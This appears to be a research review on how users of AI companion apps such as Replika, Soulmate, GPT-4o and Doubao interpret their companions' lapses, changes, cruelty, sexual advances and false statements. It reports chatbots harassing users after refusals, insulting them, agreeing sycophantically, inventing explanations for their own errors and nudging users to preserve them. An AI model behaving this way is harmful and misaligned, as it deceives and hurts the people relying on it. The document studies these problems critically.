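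Three participants told the chatbot less about themselves after it had forgotten things, while two stayed as open as before or became more open. Danisan recruited partly on Reddit and partly through personal contacts, which probably reached few people who had given up on chatbots. Nine of the 12 participants used free versions, which have smaller context windows. The thesis didn't investigate the technical cause of each lapse, and some of what participants called forgetting may have been caused by a filter or by randomness in text generation.

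According to Danisan's thesis, Skjuve and colleagues (2022) followed Replika users for 12 weeks and found that some coped with the chatbot's limitations by "reframing" them as personality traits. This second-hand account would be a clear case of a personality explanation, but Danisan doesn't say how many users did this or give an example. Danisan also writes that users took inconsistent replies for moods, citing a 1956 article about audiences' one-sided bonds with media performers and a 2007 theory paper by Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. Neither studied chatbot users, so the claim about moods is only a hypothesis.

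### Counting intimate words on the Replika forum

Vidler and Middleweek call intimate language the dominant feature of the Replika forum because it appeared in about half of their 14,081 records. But they selected those records by searching roughly 158,000 posts and comments for 321 terms, 86 of which were intimate, such as "I love" and "best friend". A post could enter the sample by declaring love for a Replika without mentioning any fault, so the selection rule produced much of that share.

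The overlap between the two kinds of record gives a better estimate. Of the 14,081 records, 7,032 contained intimate language, which leaves 7,049 that contained only error terms. Another 976 contained both. The share of error records with intimate language is then

976 / (7,049 + 976) = 976 / 8,025 ≈ 12 percent.

About one in eight error records used intimate language, compared with 4 or 5 percent of the whole forum. Errors may prompt people to express affection, or posts about errors may be longer and so more likely to contain intimate language.

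Even the 12 percent is rough, because the search matched strings of letters anywhere in a post, including inside longer words. The list of intimate terms includes "erp", short for erotic role-play, and those letters also occur in "interpret". The list of language errors includes "misinterpret", so a complaint that Replika had misinterpreted a question would count as both an error and an intimate remark. The phrase "like a stranger" is on both an error list and the intimate list. Vidler and Middleweek drew up the terms with help from Claude, an AI model, and did not measure the terms' accuracy against posts sorted by hand.

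The word "love" counts as positive in the sentiment scores, whatever the writer feels. Each record's score is also an average over its sentences, so a post with one adoring sentence and one despairing sentence can score the same as a post with no feeling. On a scale from −1 to 1, records with intimate language averaged 0.198, while records with the four kinds of error averaged between 0.035 and 0.074, which is neutral or barely positive.

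An update in December 2020 erased much of what companions had stored about their users. Posts tripled in the following weeks, and the average score fell to 0.102. Vidler and Middleweek describe the reaction as grief, but 0.102 is higher than the average for any kind of error. The surge in posts is better evidence than the score that the update mattered to people.

The count also can't separate mental explanations from mechanical ones. Its terms for poor grasp of context include both "memory bug", which blames the software, and "pretends I didn't", which suggests that the companion is acting deliberately. To protect users' anonymity, Vidler and Middleweek quote no identifiable comments, so readers can't sort the explanations themselves.

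### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, saying the app gave minors replies unsuitable for their age. Soon afterwards, users well beyond Italy found that their companions refused erotic role-play. Vice reported that some companions answered advances with "let's change the subject" and that some seemed not to remember who the user was. Replika's developer, Luka, had announced new safety measures and filters without saying what they did, and one user complained that everyone was "speculating in the dark". Within days, some companions seemed to respond to advances again. When Vice tested one, it mostly deflected requests for sex one Tuesday and suggested making out the next day.

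Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, describes Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had been in a relationship with a Replika called Lily Rose for three years. After the change, he called her "a shell of her former self" and said it broke his heart "that she knows it". Sometimes the old Lily Rose seemed to return and then turned cold again, which he put down to a code update. He thought a software change had damaged someone who was aware of the damage.

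Users who blamed a filter may have been right. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, note that Luka might have adjusted its filters several times. They describe the removal of erotic role-play as a response to the Italian order, but Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, told Tong that it had nothing to do with Italy. Even users who were right about the filter could not be sure why Luka had introduced it. In late March, Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

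De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 posts from Replika forums in the weeks before 3 February with 9,721 from the rest of the month. Posts rose from 93 to 374 a day, and negative ones from 23 to 141. They found no comparable shift towards negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so the time of year and a general dislike of updates are unlikely to explain the change.

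The posts show both grief and consumer anger. Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, while those mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and only 40 to losing it altogether.

### Soulmate and GPT-4o

Later in 2023, the companion app Soulmate closed. Scientific American reports that users learned it was in trouble a few days beforehand, which gave them time to say goodbye. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of them open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, metaphorically or literally. According to Syracuse University, a few were merely disappointed, while others were distraught.

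Most of the 58 also coped by saving their companion's persona so that they could recreate it on another platform. This fits badly with the idea that the companion literally died, unless the user believes in something like reincarnation. It makes more sense if the user thinks of the companion as living in the app and able to move to another. But the same persona produces different replies on a different model, so each user then had to decide whether the new chatbot was the old companion.

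The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o knew exactly what had caused the change. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) recounts that thousands of people posted petitions and testimonials within hours, many with the hashtag #Keep4o. According to The Decoder, Lai found in 1,482 of their posts that people grieved for the model much as they would for a dead friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back as an option, then set 13 February 2026 as the date for its final removal.

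People grieved GPT-4o even though they knew that OpenAI had replaced it, which is as good a mechanical explanation as any user could give. Some may have been attached to the model itself, and others to a companion with its own name and history that ran on the model.

*Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) studied people with ChatGPT companions through 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. How these users saw their companion depended partly on how much will of its own they believed it had and partly on how much freedom they thought the platform allowed it. People who think this way may readily feel that the company is silencing their companion, as some did after the move to GPT-5. To preserve the relationship, some users wrote new instructions for the companion's behaviour or moved it to another AI product.

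De Freitas and colleagues have since compared the Replika and GPT-5 updates in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. Negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent on the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forum. Users of both chatbots said that theirs felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing such loss, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health.

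The smaller rise for ChatGPT doesn't show that its users were better prepared, although OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance and Luka changed Replika without warning. The rises could also differ because Replika users lost a sexual relationship and many people on a ChatGPT forum use it only for work. The size of the Replika rise is uncertain. The daily averages in the 2024 analysis imply that about 25 percent of posts were already negative before the update, nearly twice the later figure, so the result depends a lot on which posts researchers include and how they classify them.

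### Experiments on whether the companion is still the same

Most users see a chatbot that forgets a birthday as the same chatbot, only forgetful. Sudden coldness has a different effect, and research on personal identity cited by De Freitas and colleagues may explain why. When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they give more weight to moral character and personality than to memory, even with loved ones who have a neurodegenerative disease. If users judge chatbots the same way, they should see a forgetful companion as impaired and a suddenly cold one as someone else. Danisan's interviews and the Replika posts fit this prediction, but they come from different people using different products.

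A chatbot that forgets everything at once may also seem like a stranger, so the difference between forgetting and a change of personality isn't absolute. Some Replika users experienced this in February 2023, when their companions appeared not to know them.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the effect of coldness in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend and didn't pay for it. Each person imagined that the company had updated the app that day. Some read that the companion thought and acted as before. Others read that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold. Half of each group also read that the company let users return to the original companion. Everyone then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn.

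People who imagined a cold companion gave an average mourning rating of 51, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. The option to return lowered the rating for a cold companion to 39, but raised it from 8 to 16 among people who imagined no change. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the offer made people wonder whether the update had changed something they couldn't see.

Participants also rated whether the companion had lost its original identity, and these ratings statistically accounted for much of the effect of coldness on mourning. But they rated identity loss and mourning on the same page, in response to an imagined event. The belief that the companion was gone may have produced the mourning, or the thought of being rejected may have led people to describe it as gone.

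A second experiment, with 302 users, used updates that improved the app. In one version, the companion became much better at understanding language. In the other, it could talk to thousands more people at once and was "deeply in love" with over 600 of them. The second scenario came from the film *Her*, in which a man discovers something similar about his AI companion.

| Imagined update | Loss of original identity (out of 100) | Mourning (out of 100) |
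|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better understanding of language | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to and loves many other users | 57 | 40 |

Better language made the companion seem considerably less like itself but caused little mourning. When the companion loved hundreds of other people, ratings of identity change were only somewhat higher, but mourning nearly doubled. A user can therefore think her companion has changed a great deal without grieving much, as long as the change doesn't threaten the relationship.

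Grief over a companion also differs from disappointment with a product. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things for good. The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more. On average, they rated their expected mourning at 64 out of 100 for the Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. Replika's chief executive helped post the survey on the company's official forums, so it probably reached unusually loyal customers.

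### Injury, captivity, replacement or product change

Users' accounts of a changed companion fall roughly into four groups. The table gives an example of each and the software change that most closely matches it. The last column is an inference from how these systems work, since users seldom learned exactly what a company had changed.

| Reading | What the user supposes | Example | Software change it resembles |
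|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | It is the same companion, but part of it is missing | A Replika user told Tong that the company had "lobotomized" his companion | A model or filter that no longer allows certain kinds of reply |
| Captivity | It is unchanged inside but cannot speak or act freely | A user wrote that her Replika wanted to be free and was "being monitored" | A filter that blocks some replies and leaves the rest alone |
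| Replacement | It is gone, and a stranger answers under its name | Boles reports users saying their chatbot had become "someone else" | A new model using the old persona and memories |
| Product change | The company has altered a service | Replika users asked for refunds | Any of these |

Explanations that treat the companion as having a mind have some basis in how the software behaves. If a filter blocks only sexual replies, the companion stays affectionate on every other subject, as a person might if forbidden to discuss one thing. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a different model began answering under the old companion's name. Like the folk theories that Fabes and colleagues describe, these explanations can describe what happened correctly even when they are wrong about the cause.

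The captivity example comes from *I tell him everything that I do*, in which Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts on the Replika forum and 4,401 comments on them. They reworded the quotations to protect users' privacy, so the general meaning is better evidence than the exact wording. In the captivity example, the chatbot itself had suggested the idea by telling the user that someone was monitoring it. Another user felt that the company had exploited and mistreated her companion as well as its customers.

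Users who see their companion as the company's captive can be angry with the company and still love the companion. But Henriksen and colleagues found that some users had stopped trusting both the company, Luka, and their Replika. One described a mixture of hatred, love and bitterness towards whatever Replika was, "or has become".

For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, the MIT study of Reddit users, researchers gathered 307,717 usable posts from five forums about relationships with AI. They read a random sample of 500, and about a tenth of these concerned the disruption or end of a relationship with a companion. They found that users separated the companion from the infrastructure behind it. Users differed over who or what had caused a change and whether anyone could reverse it.

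Users who explained the change differently also responded to it differently. The Prompt Index's *Endings for AI Companions*, a summary of the study, describes users who thought the companion was intact but restricted by platform rules, and who tried to rescue its old persona. Others thought its core identity had changed, and they were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

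The MIT researchers also found that people who considered a change reversible got trapped in cycles of trying to fix it. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the option to return to the original companion reduced mourning, but those participants read that the company was offering a way back, while many forum users could only hope that the right instructions would restore their companion. Forum posts may also exaggerate the pattern, because someone still trying to fix a companion has more reason to keep posting than someone who has accepted the loss.

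Users also switch between interpretations. The user who told Tong that the company had "lobotomized" his Replika then said, "The person I knew is gone." The first remark implies that his companion had survived with an injury, and the second that it hadn't survived. Any count of how many users hold each interpretation would therefore be rough, and would probably vary with the day the researcher asked.

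### China in 2026

In the summer of 2026, many people in China lost their AI companions for a publicly stated reason. On 10 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four partner agencies issued a rule on AI services that imitate people, and it took effect on 15 July. Just Security describes the rule as an attempt to regulate emotional attachment directly. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that the rule bans services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships".

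Two of China's biggest chatbots dropped their companion features the same day. Alibaba's Qwen closed its feature at once. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before it permanently deleted them on 15 October. Doubao's and Maoxiang's servers aren't connected, and users suspected that the transferred characters would not be the ones they knew.

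Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, had talked to a Doubao character called Scaramouche for about two years, at one point for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that she could understand the business and regulatory realities behind the closure, but she still felt that the platform had "effectively ended our relationship". Even with this explanation, she regarded Scaramouche as a complete person with emotions, pride and hidden vulnerabilities.

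Grief is therefore poor evidence of how someone explains a failure. People who know about the rule or the new model grieve too, so a sad forum post doesn't show that its author thinks the companion has been injured or locked away. Li also had less to explain than Replika users did in 2023, because her companion didn't turn cold or start to contradict himself, and the company announced that it would shut him down.

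Sixth Tone's story is based on a few grieving people, and those who lost a companion without minding much had little reason to appear in it. Just Security mentions parents who were relieved by the rule because their small children had been using AI companions heavily.

Another user in the story, Chen, had built a Doubao character based on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice and details of his background and personality. She and the character exchanged more than 35,000 messages in less than a year. When the closure came, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to create a new version of the character on another platform, but Sixth Tone wrote that "it never felt the same". A different model might well have given different replies based on the same description. It is also possible that the replies were close enough but Chen could not forget she was talking to a copy.

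## How users explain cruel, sexual and false statements

When a companion calls its user a failure, the insult looks deliberate in a way that forgetting her birthday does not, though both may be malfunctions. The insult is a complete sentence, addressed to her in the companion's usual voice and as fluent as a compliment, so nothing in the wording suggests a fault. People who think someone meant to hurt them want to know why. In Malle's terms, they look for a reason for the insult, whereas they would look for a cause of the forgetting. An unwanted sexual advance or a false confession is just as fluent and also looks deliberate.

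Most of the evidence comes from Replika before the spring of 2023. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), researchers gathered 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 people had posted as screenshots on Replika's Reddit forum over six years. They read 2,000 themselves and had GPT-4o sort the rest. About 29 percent contained behaviour they counted as harmful. Of those, 19 percent involved false or misleading statements, 16 percent sexual misconduct, 13 percent dismissive replies, 6 percent verbal abuse and 3 percent apparent infidelity.

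People post the conversations that strike them, so these figures don't measure how often Replika behaved this way in general. GPT-4o may also have flagged harm too often, since the human readers found harm in only 23 percent of the excerpts they read.

### Role-taking on the Replika forum

Users who believe that a chatbot has needs can explain a hurtful message as a sign that they have neglected it. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, found many such beliefs in 582 posts about mental health that 500 people wrote on the Replika forum between June 2017 and April 2021. They called the pattern role-taking, a term from research on couples in which one partner depends on the other and puts the other's needs first. In their view, this concern for the chatbot's needs and feelings distinguishes dependence on Replika from dependence on social media.

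One user felt guilty for not talking to Replika enough and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting. Another user's Replika said it was empty inside and could not see the point of living, and the user did everything possible to "let her know she is loved". A third told Replika about a plan to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

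Users also described Replika's demands as part of its character. They called it "clingy" and "toxic", and some compared it to an abusive partner. Neediness may also serve to keep people using an app.

One person felt "extreme guilt" for "raising" a depressed Replika by being negative, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. They were probably right that their messages had affected its replies. Posters often said that Replika mirrored what users wrote to it, and a language model given despairing messages tends to continue in the same tone. But the user concluded that they had made someone ill, when starting a new conversation without those messages might have been enough to change the tone.

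Another user thought that "even their Replika" hated them, then read on the forum that the company had just updated the software, and was thankful to have checked. Learning about the update relieved this user, whereas GPT-4o users grieved even though they knew the cause. The difference may be that this user had felt rejected, and the update gave them another explanation for the Replika's behavior.

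These posts date from a time when Replika combined prewritten scripts with a language model from the GPT-3 generation, which was far less capable than current ones. Laestadius and colleagues also found the posts by searching for words such as "depressed", "lonely" and "therapist", so they read about people who were more likely than most to be struggling. The study establishes that role-taking happened and describes it well, but it doesn't show how common it was then or is now.

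### Unwanted sexual messages

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, studied people who objected to Replika's sexual behaviour. They started with 154,315 English-language Google Play reviews from September 2017 to October 2023, removed very short and very long ones, and used software to select the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 picked out 1,040 that seemed to complain of sexual harassment, and human readers rejected 240 of these, leaving 800, or about 2 percent of the negative reviews. The real share may be higher, because the researchers didn't check the other reviews for complaints the model had missed.

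The table gives the contexts they identified. Some reviews belong to more than one.

| Context | Reviews | Share of the 800 | What reviewers described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 177 | 22% | Replika continued after the user had said no several times |
| Photos | 106 | 13% | It sent sexual pictures or asked for the user's own |
| Selling | 93 | 12% | It flirted, then the app asked for payment to continue |
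| Failed safeguards | 85 | 11% | It flirted with a user who had chosen the "brother" setting |
| Early advances | 79 | 10% | It turned sexual within minutes of the first message |
| Role-play | 23 | 3% | A shared story became disturbing |
| Too little detail | 317 | 40% | The reviewer mentioned harassment without saying how it happened |

Reviewers mostly reported discomfort, disgust and disappointment, though a few described panic attacks or lost sleep. In 111 reviews, people raised concerns about privacy or about children using the app, and 21 reviewers said they were minors.

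Many users blamed the company, Luka, and accused it of using sex to sell subscriptions. They had some evidence, since blurred pictures often came with an offer to unblur them for money. Reviewers who compared Replika to a prostitute were both insulting the chatbot and criticising the business model.

Others blamed the people who had talked to Replika before them. One reasoned that if Replika learned from conversations, "people have changed this AI into a big pervert". They may be partly right. Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 the app ran on the company's own version of GPT-2, which it had trained further on user feedback. If enough users rewarded flirtation, the model would have become more flirtatious even with people who had never encouraged it.

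A few reviewers decided there was no AI and employees were typing the messages. One said the person behind the AI had admitted to watching them through the phone's camera. That reviewer probably got the idea of a hidden human from the chatbot.

The timing of the complaints suggests that product decisions led to them. Replika's avatars began sending selfies in September 2022, though at first only female avatars sent erotic ones. Male avatars began doing so in December, when complaints of harassment peaked at almost 3 percent of all reviews. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic role-play in February 2023. They had also risen around the time of two model changes, in 2020 and 2021. This doesn't prove what caused any single message, but the pattern is hard to explain by individual Replikas' personalities.

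Reviewers were especially disturbed that Replika ignored the word "stop", which would be a deliberate violation if a person did it. A language model receives "stop" as more text to respond to unless other software treats it as a command. During a role-play, the model can respond to a protest as if it were part of the scene. The "brother" setting could fail similarly if the software didn't pass it to the model, or if the model's training outweighed it. Reviewers also complained that downvoting such replies changed nothing.

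These reviews are a poor guide to how attached users explain the same behaviour. Negative reviews over-represent people who had already rejected the product, and some of these reviewers had used it for less than an hour. The software removed positive reviews, which would have excluded anyone who forgave the advances and wrote a warm review. To save money, the researchers also excluded reviews of more than 68 tokens, where users would have had more room to explain what they thought was going on.

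But some of the 800 had clearly been attached to Replika. In 20 reviews, people wrote that it used to be better. One of them had relied on it as a listener "when I had no one else" and found the change painful to watch. The reviewer described a therapy bot turning into something sexual, which resembles the accounts of companions that changed overnight in 2023.

### Insults and prejudice

Attached users are easier to find in *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), which studies how people deal with discriminatory remarks by their AI companions. The researchers collected 77 complaints from seven social media platforms and interviewed 20 people from six countries. All 20 had used companion apps for more than six months and at least five hours a week. One wrote love letters to her companion almost every day and had held a virtual wedding with him.

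The remarks were often personal. One companion said that a participant's pink hair looked ugly. Another participant sought comfort from her companion after being bullied, and it told her that fat girls in high school are nobodies. When an AI boyfriend suddenly said something discriminatory, it felt to the participant less like a system error than a friend's betrayal.

The researchers sorted the participants' folk theories into three groups. Seventeen people described the AI as a machine and blamed its training data, its design or its developers. Eleven described it as a "cosplayer", a performer whose prejudices belonged to the role. All 20 described it as a "baby" that others could teach or corrupt. Nine people gave all three descriptions, though not necessarily of the same companion.

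The cosplayer theory is close to how the software works, since the model writes whatever fits the persona. One participant courted a character who turned him down for being poor. He then wrote that years had passed and he had become a billionaire, and the character declared her love. One line of text reversed her answer, which suggests that the rejection came from the story rather than a settled opinion of him. Another participant wasn't sure whether to teach a patriarchal character from ancient Chinese history about gender equality.

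According to the baby theory, an AI is cruel because of how people have raised it. Like the reviewer who thought that people had made Replika a pervert, several participants believed that irresponsible users had taught the AI bad things, which it then repeated to others. This can happen when a company trains a model on users' conversations or ratings, but conversation alone doesn't change the model. The theory also implies that users can teach the AI to behave better. Eleven participants reasoned with their companions about prejudice, and one compared this to teaching a naughty child.

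Arguing with the AI can appear to work. One participant said the AI usually objects at first but then gives in until it fully agrees. A sycophantic model would do the same, and its agreement would last only as long as the argument stayed in the context window or a stored memory. Another participant noticed that her companion had become gentler with her, but she expected it to make discriminatory remarks again if she talked to it from a new account.

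Some participants also spoke to the companion as if its feelings were hurt. One suggested the line "I know you feel wronged, but you can't talk like that". The woman who had held the virtual wedding had used the app's backtrack feature, which deletes part of a conversation, but she had misgivings. She asked whether anyone would make a boyfriend forget months of shared memories because of "something he said in anger". She also told the researchers that an algorithm drives the AI's behaviour, and that she had suspected someone was deliberately controlling it behind the scenes.

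The researchers matched each theory with a way of responding. People who see the companion as a machine regenerate the reply or give it a low rating, those who see it as a baby argue with it, and those who see it as a cosplayer edit the character. The researchers warn that the match is loose. They couldn't have tested it with 20 people, most of whom held several theories at once. They also recruited people who had complained in public and tried to correct their companions. Users who quietly accept an insult might explain it differently.

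### What users felt

A separate large-scale analysis of almost the same Replika screenshots measured users' emotions, which are indirect evidence of how they explain failures. Software grouped the conversations by topic and labelled each accompanying post with one of six emotions. Almost half of the posts expressed joy. About 5.5 percent of the conversations were transgressions, a category covering insults, threats, domination, privacy worries and immoral subjects such as drugs. Another 0.9 percent were communication breakdowns, meaning technical glitches and obviously scripted replies.

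The 5.5 percent is far below the 29 percent that *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* counts as harmful in nearly the same archive. The figures differ largely because the lower one is based on each conversation's main topic, while the higher one includes any harmful reply, even a dismissive remark in an otherwise friendly chat.

People who shared more transgressions expressed more fear and less love, but not significantly more anger or sadness. People who shared more breakdowns expressed more anger and sadness. The differences were small for transgressions. The percentage of fearful posts would be about 3 points higher for a user who shared only transgressions than for one who shared none. In the same comparison for breakdowns, the percentage of sad posts would be about 12 points higher.

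There is some evidence that when Replika was cruel, people feared it as something with a mind. Fear also rose with deep conversations, and when the researchers read those posts, they found that it often arose when Replika hinted at being conscious or seemed to have evil intentions. This doesn't show that people who were annoyed when Replika broke saw it as a product.

But the averages hide differences within each category. Hurtful language on its own was associated with anger, and threats with sadness. The threats included talk of ending the relationship, and the grouping didn't separate the user's words from Replika's, so some of the sadness may have come from users who were saying goodbye. The emotion labels matched human judgement about three-quarters of the time, but they can't show whether someone is sad about a glitch because a product has failed or because a friend seems unwell.

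### Lying, confessing or making things up

Engineers call a plausible but false output a hallucination. *New sources of inaccuracy* attributes hallucinations to next-token prediction and predicts that they will persist for as long as models work that way. When a user asks a companion about its day, it may describe a walk it never took, because a likely answer resembles what a person would say.

Users could attribute some false statements to ignorance rather than intent, such as one Replika's claim that the French Open was a golf tournament. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* puts such errors in the same category as Replika's false claims about itself, so its 19 percent figure for that category doesn't show how often the chatbot misled people about what it was. One Replika wrote that it didn't feel like an AI anymore, and others claimed to be pregnant. The researchers suspect that the makers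 designed such claims to build intimacy, but a model trained on human writing might produce them without being designed to.

No study appears to have counted how often attached users call such statements lying, teasing, confusion or hallucination. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) examined hallucinations that users reported in reviews of AI mobile apps. It reports that these reviews were significantly more negative in tone, but a negative tone doesn't show whether the reviewer suspected a lie or a mistake. The study also covered AI apps in general, and few people are attached to most of them.

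The Replika studies contain scattered examples. The clearest accusation of deceit comes from a user in the study by Laestadius and colleagues, who complained that Replika was trying to "gaslight" them into thinking they had anxiety or depression. Gaslighting means deliberately making someone doubt their own mind, so this user assumed Replika knew they had neither. Replika had scripts for mental health support at the time, and a word in the user's message may have triggered one.

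The closest any user came to calling Replika confused was one man's remark that his was behaving "crazy" when it switched rapidly between affection and threats to steal his soul. Some users found even harmful replies funny, but that doesn't mean they thought Replika was teasing. Most of these posts were written before "hallucination" became a common word for chatbot errors, so users had to describe the errors in other terms.

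Users often don't call the statement false. One user, whose companion had described sex with others, wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it." Another man stopped using Replika for a while because he felt it had cheated, then missed his "virtual girlfriend". No affair had taken place, so the confession was false. These men reacted as though it were true, or at least true within the relationship, so they had to explain infidelity rather than an error.

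Some of the reviewers studied by Namvarpour and colleagues reported that Replika said it could see them through the camera, and one said it claimed to have recorded a video. The researchers think these claims were probably hallucinations. Reviewers who believed the claims thought Replika had told the truth about spying on them, so they weren't worried that it was lying.

A user's question can also prompt a false confession. One reviewer asked whether the people behind the app were child predators and got an answer that amounted to yes. A model that tends to agree will often confirm whatever a question suggests, but the answer looks like an admission to a frightened user.

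### Emotion, coping and personality

The table sorts the main examples. Its last two columns are inferences, because none of these researchers had access to the logs, which record everything the software sent to the model and received from it.

| What the chatbot did | How a user explained it | Kind of explanation | Likely mechanical cause | What the logs could settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a discriminatory remark | Like something a boyfriend "said in anger" | Emotion | The persona, or prejudice in the training text | Which instructions and earlier messages the model had received |
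| Behaved differently after an update | It hated the user | Emotion | A model change | What the update had altered |
| Wrote that it was depressed | The user had "raised" it badly | Personality, with a hint of coping | Despairing messages in the context window | Whether the user, the model or a script first mentioned depression |
| Demanded attention | It was "clingy" or "toxic" | Personality | Scripts, or training that rewarded neediness | Whether a script or the model produced the demands |
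| Made sexual advances after a refusal | Other users had made it a "pervert" | Personality | Training on user feedback, or a sales feature | Whether the refusal and the relationship setting reached the model |
| Described sex with others | It had cheated | A deliberate act | A role-play, or a leading question | Who introduced the subject |
| Claimed to be filming | Someone was watching | Hidden human operator | Invented text | Whether the app had used the camera, if the logs cover this |

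In these examples, users most often attribute such statements to the AI's personality, though words like "creepy" and "toxic" can describe an app as easily as a character. Users less often attribute the statements to a passing emotion.

There is little evidence that users give coping explanations. None of these studies quotes a user who thought a companion had been cruel or dishonest to protect itself from pain. The user with the depressed Replika came closest, but explained how it had become depressed without describing the depression as a way of coping. The participant who wrote "I know you feel wronged" treated a prejudiced remark as a reaction to being hurt, but did so to get a gentler reply and may not have believed it. The researchers were looking for harm and ways to correct it, so they may have missed coping explanations that users gave.

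Even a complete screenshot may not show why a chatbot said something cruel. One user asked Replika what it had learned about them, and it answered, "You're a failure." If the user had called themselves a failure the week before, Replika may have retrieved a stored memory and repeated it at a bad time. If they had never used the word, the model may have picked an unlikely continuation by chance or imitated an insult from its training text. The reply would look the same in each case, including to someone who believed Replika had spoken out of spite.

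## How chatbots and user communities supply the explanations

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that when a companion changes, its user typically has no record of what the company altered. She can ask the chatbot, which will answer within seconds, or other users, who may have seen the same change. Either can give her an explanation she wouldn't have thought of herself. The chatbot's explanation can also affect its later behavior.

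### How a chatbot's explanation can come true

In this invented example, a woman has an AI companion called Theo, whose instructions describe a devoted, sensitive man. Her messages about her mother's funeral have dropped out of the context window, so Theo asks how her mother is. "You know she died," she writes. "Why would you ask me that?" Theo apologises and says he couldn't bear to think about the funeral because seeing her in pain hurts him too much.

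The model had no information about why it had asked the question. Its input was the persona, the recent conversation and her reproach, which mentioned the death and implied that Theo had known about it all along. A sensitive character who had made this mistake would probably give an emotional reason, so the model wrote one. It could just as easily have written that the earlier messages were missing, but that would have suited the character less.

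She tells Theo that he needn't hide his feelings from her, and he thanks her. The next evening she mentions the funeral bill. The model's input now includes a statement that Theo can't bear to think about the funeral, which makes a short, evasive reply more likely. When she gets one, she takes it as further evidence of his grief. Her explanation predicted Theo's reply, but only because it was part of the input.

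This effect should fade once the exchange drops out of the context window, but it could last for months if the software has saved a memory such as "Theo finds it painful to talk about her mother".

If she had asked instead whether Theo had run out of context, a model that tends to agree with users might have answered yes, again without any information about the cause. That answer would have been right and might have led her to save the fact as a memory, but it would have been a guess. A chatbot's mechanical explanation of its own lapse isn't automatically more trustworthy than an emotional one.

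No study appears to have followed this whole sequence in real conversations with companions, but some evidence supports parts of it. Some companions in *Large Language Lovers* asked users to create "memory documents" about the relationship, and participants interpreted such behaviour as an instinct for self-preservation. When a user pastes one of these documents into a new chat, it becomes part of the model's input. If it describes a companion who fears being forgotten, the model will probably write like one.

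A chatbot can also supply an explanation that its user doesn't want. A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the Reddit forum that *My Boyfriend is AI* examined, wrote that GPT-5 had denied being the companion she knew from GPT-4o and called itself "not the same being". A different model was indeed writing the replies, but GPT-5 could not compare itself with GPT-4o by introspection, and with other instructions it might have told her that nothing had changed.

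### When users ask a chatbot to account for an error

In a master's thesis at Radboud University, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied how people respond when a chatbot gets a fact wrong. The thesis draws on a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal found 24 in which the user pursued an error over several messages, and analysed six of them closely.

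In one exchange, a user asked about the asteroid Perdix, and the chatbot gave its number as 11195. The user suggested 8758, and the chatbot agreed and apologised. The user then asked, "why did you say 11195? did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied it and blamed "an error in the information provided". When the user persisted, it replied that an AI can't hallucinate because it has no sensations, and that it had made an error in processing the information. Later it suggested that it might have confused two separate facts. The chatbot could not check any of these three explanations.

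The chatbot's denial also shows that models don't always agree with the cause a user proposes. The word "hallucinate" has both a human and a technical meaning, and the chatbot responded to the human one.

Erdal calls a chatbot's explanations of its own earlier replies "performative accountability". The user treats the chatbot as someone who can explain their conduct, and the model produces text that sounds like an explanation, although it has no memory of why it generated the earlier reply. Its input includes the text of that reply but not the computation that produced it.

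Some explanations described actions that had never happened. After giving a user several wrong links to a laptop support page, the chatbot suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had not checked anything. When another user rejected two sets of lyrics for the hymn "Babylon is Fallen", the chatbot explained that many versions of the hymn existed. That would be a reasonable excuse from a person, but Erdal couldn't find either set of lyrics online.

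Erdal also describes an experiment in which Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It said no. When they asked if it was sure, it said it "misspoke" and that the number was prime, which is correct. When they asked again, it said "further examination" had shown the number was not prime. The chatbot changed its answer whenever the researchers expressed doubt, and each time it described a reconsideration that would justify the change.

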